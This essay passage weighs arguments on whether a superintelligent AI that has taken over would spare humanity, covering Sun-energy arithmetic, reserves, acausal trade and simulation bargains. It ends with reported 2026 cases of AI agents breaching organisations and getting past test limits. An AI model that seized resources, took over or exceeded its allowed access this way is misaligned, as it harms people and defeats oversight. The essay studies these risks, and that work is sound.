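Yudkowsky's argument, published in September 2024, concerns the item in the table that would require the AI to give up the least. Bernard Arnault, who controls the luxury-goods company LVMH, had about $170 billion. Yudkowsky calculates that the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is the same as the fraction of that fortune represented by $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he won't give it to you just because he can.

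The argument is meant to refute the claim that superintelligences that don't care about us will still leave us alone because the Solar System is large. It doesn't rule out an AI that cares. Yudkowsky points out that such an AI wouldn't need the Solar System to be large. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly 0.0005% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth (arithmetic). He says that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but that almost everything depends on whether he wants to.

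One difference between the two cases is that Arnault already has his money, while sunlight will reach the Earth unless the AI blocks it. Many people who wouldn't give a stranger $77 also wouldn't steal $77 from one. But this difference protects humans only if the AI has something like a reluctance to steal, which an indifferent AI lacks.

The argument also depends on the AI wanting all the light it can get. Yudkowsky expects this mainly because a company whose AI ran off to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody would call it a failure and build another. Training an AI on harder problems also tends to make it more persistent. He adds that a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy, since that could be the easiest way to get things done.

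This seems right about what companies want to build, but it leaves open whether an AI that persists at a task would come to want all the available energy. A chess program plays for every pawn but doesn't try to acquire a second board. Yudkowsky would reply that one ambitious AI among many is enough, which is hard to rebut unless the other AIs stop it.

His figure also understates what the AI would give up. With the crude shields, the loss would be equivalent to about $2 billion of Arnault's fortune. This strengthens his conclusion about indifferent AIs and weakens the hope that an AI will protect the Earth because doing so takes almost none of its resources.

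### Soares on why nothing would be left alone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, answers the common question of why an indifferent AI would bother with the little energy on Earth when there is so much elsewhere. He argues that the AI can take both, as long as the energy in living things is worth more than the effort of collecting it.

He recalls, but has not rechecked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That is about right for land. But all living things together hold roughly 2 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in about 50 microseconds (arithmetic). Burning them would be worthwhile only for an AI still short of power. Once it had a swarm of solar collectors, it would kill people by taking their sunlight, without needing to touch them.

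Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. The first AI might find it easier to get rid of them than to defend itself against whatever they make next. A reserve makes this worry more serious because the AI has promised not to look inside it.

A commenter replies that the AI could provide several superintelligent police officers for every human with much less than a trillionth of its resources. But the officers would be inside the reserve, which would break the AI's promise to stay out. The AI might instead require the residents never to build advanced AI and to let it inspect their computers from outside. These conditions would at least give it a reason to leave them alone, though the residents would lose some independence.

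Soares uses horses to illustrate what could save people. Cars now do the work horses did, and the horses that remain are there because some humans like them. He thinks an AI that cared about humans in that way would let them live, but that nobody knows how to build such an AI.

### Could a little concern be enough?

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied under Soares's post that tiny preferences matter when the stakes are tiny. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and on honouring gods that most people don't believe in. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would care less than that about the civilisation that made it.

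In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and that even sparing the Earth from environmental catastrophe would take less than a billionth of its long-run resources. He gives about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 70% chance that they would have such a motive and that it would be enough. These are guesses, and he calls the notes "low-effort".

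Greenblatt accepts that everyone would die if AIs held all the power and had no motive of any kind to spare humans. Soares says his post is only about an AI that is utterly indifferent. The two camps therefore agree about indifferent AIs but disagree about how likely an AI is to be indifferent.

Greenblatt's reply is also less reassuring for the residents of a reserve than it might seem, because an AI that cares a little about humans could act on that concern using few resources. He notes that an AI might boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which could take about a trillionth of its resources. Either option would take fewer resources than maintaining a reserve with forests and a working climate.

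In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader objects that slightly valuing something doesn't lead to spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. If an AI has to give up one galaxy to spare the Earth, it may prefer the galaxy, even if that is only a billionth of what it will eventually own. Greenblatt answers that he means a kind of concern that would lead the AI to devote a share of whatever it has to what it cares about. He thinks people show something like it, since few would kill an alien species to take its planet, however useful the planet was.

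Both describe possible minds, and the argument can't settle which kind training produces. Greenblatt has become somewhat less optimistic. In a later comment, he gave about a 35% chance that AIs would, for their own reasons, spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, adds that even real concern for humans could go wrong. People who love nature might still edit out parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that liked humans might edit them too, or freeze their values as they were in the 2020s. If it could spare only a little matter, it might put everyone in a simulation and leave them there.

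A territorial guarantee seems to avoid part of this problem, because an AI that stays out can't easily edit anyone. Another commenter under Soares's post suggests that AIs trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of other beings without caring much about them. Such an AI would be the best candidate for keeping a border, but it might stay out and still let harm cross. Many people who would never walk into a neighbour's garden will put up a building that shades it, as the Florida hotel's owners did.

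### Repayment and judgement

An AI with no concern for humans might still spare them if someone else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt suggests the reward could come from aliens the AI might one day meet, or through "acausal trade", in which two parties that can't communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. He thinks at least some powerful beings would probably value human survival and give up a little to secure it.

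Soares grants that an AI might sell humans to aliens, but he means stored records of their brains. If that is what buyers want, the AI doesn't need a living Earth. It could also use the records to rebuild people later for a buyer who preferred them alive. A possible sale protects a reserve only if the buyers care how people lived before the sale and can check. A buyer arriving a million years later would find it much easier to count people than to learn whether the AI had dimmed their Sun.

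David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) builds on an idea he traces to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. If humans elsewhere, or in a luckier history, succeed in building a friendly AI, they could simulate young civilisations whose AIs have just taken over and reward any AI that spared its humans. An AI that can't tell whether it is in such a simulation has a reason to spare its humans, since it would lose only one planet if its world turned out to be real.

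Matolcsi wants the AI to change itself so that it can't harm humans on Earth, and only then to expand. The order matters because the larger the AI's territory grows, the less plausible it becomes that someone is simulating all of it, and by then the restriction is already part of the AI.

This would protect a reserve better than a promise to stay out, since it rules out harm by any route. But the simulators would have to test for it. If they rewarded every AI that kept off the Earth, they would get AIs that did only that. The AI would also have to give up more than one planet if it had to shield the Earth from its swarm. Soares has argued separately that decision theory won't rescue humanity like this. The argument depends on what people in some other world would choose to reward, which nobody can check.

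### How much time would it save?

Christiano thinks an AI is more likely to ruin the Earth through pollution from rapid industrial growth than by building a Dyson swarm. An AI in a hurry would build on Earth first, and limits on heat and pollution would slow it down while it had nowhere else to build.

Most estimates of the time it would save by ignoring those limits are short. Christiano guessed closer to a month than a year, and Greenblatt estimated under a month. One LessWrong user thought an AI could gain at most several years by boiling the oceans, but guessed the actual gain would be a few days.

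These estimates are plausible if the AI can move its industry into space early. If it used 1% of the sample clause's 51 terawatts for launches, and a tenth of that energy ended up in the cargo, it could send about 26 million tonnes a year beyond the Earth's gravity (arithmetic). The factories it built there could then multiply without warming the Earth. Launches might still harm the ozone layer, so they would need their own limits.

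Nobody knows how soon this could happen. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a civilisation of superhuman AIs to develop nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI calls for more careful thought about such claims. Forethought expects industrial growth to start later and run more slowly than the growth in AI's intelligence, because building a robot takes longer than improving software. If so, machines might spend a decade or more mainly on Earth.

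A month's delay hardly matters to an AI with no rivals. By a common estimate, the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion. By this measure, even leaving the whole Sun alone is a small loss, because there are so many other stars. The losses in the table are large only while the Sun is nearly all the AI has.

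A month's delay can matter a great deal in a race between AIs. If two AIs each double their machines every year and one waits a month, the other ends up with about 6% more machines. If they double every six weeks, it ends up with about 65% more, which could decide a war. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, and Greenblatt lists an uncoordinated industrial race among the cases where a little concern for humans isn't enough.

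He gives two others. An impatient AI might value a month now far more than galaxies later. An AI might also intend to protect people but never do it, as large organisations often neglect easy tasks that are nobody's priority. Keeping a gap in a swarm aligned with the Earth for a million years sounds like such a task.

AIs that could check on each other would all do better by accepting the same limit, since none would then fall behind by obeying it. Humans could help by publishing their own counts of each AI's machines. The limit would have to be in place before the race began, because an AI that was already behind would have the most to gain by breaking it.

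### What agents did in 2026

Yudkowsky supports his claim about persistence with a single case from 2024, in which OpenAI's o1 worked around a fault in a security test instead of giving up. Larger cases followed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

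METR thought the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The people at Hugging Face were just in the way, which is roughly how Yudkowsky and Soares expect an indifferent AI to treat everyone. The cases also show that capable agents can get past limits their developers believed were secure.

These cases are weaker evidence about an AI that has accepted a border. The agents had made no promise to Hugging Face, and some of the limits were badly built. A superintelligent AI that had agreed to a guarantee might have reasons to keep it that these agents lacked, such as how other AIs would respond if it broke the agreement. It might also be much better at telling which breaches anyone would notice.

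In all the incidents, the agents broke into systems where they weren't allowed, so there is no direct evidence here on whether an AI that respected a border would make sacrifices to keep its heat from crossing it. A better test would give agents a task they could finish faster by damaging something outside their assigned area, without entering it, and measure how much speed they gave up to avoid the damage.
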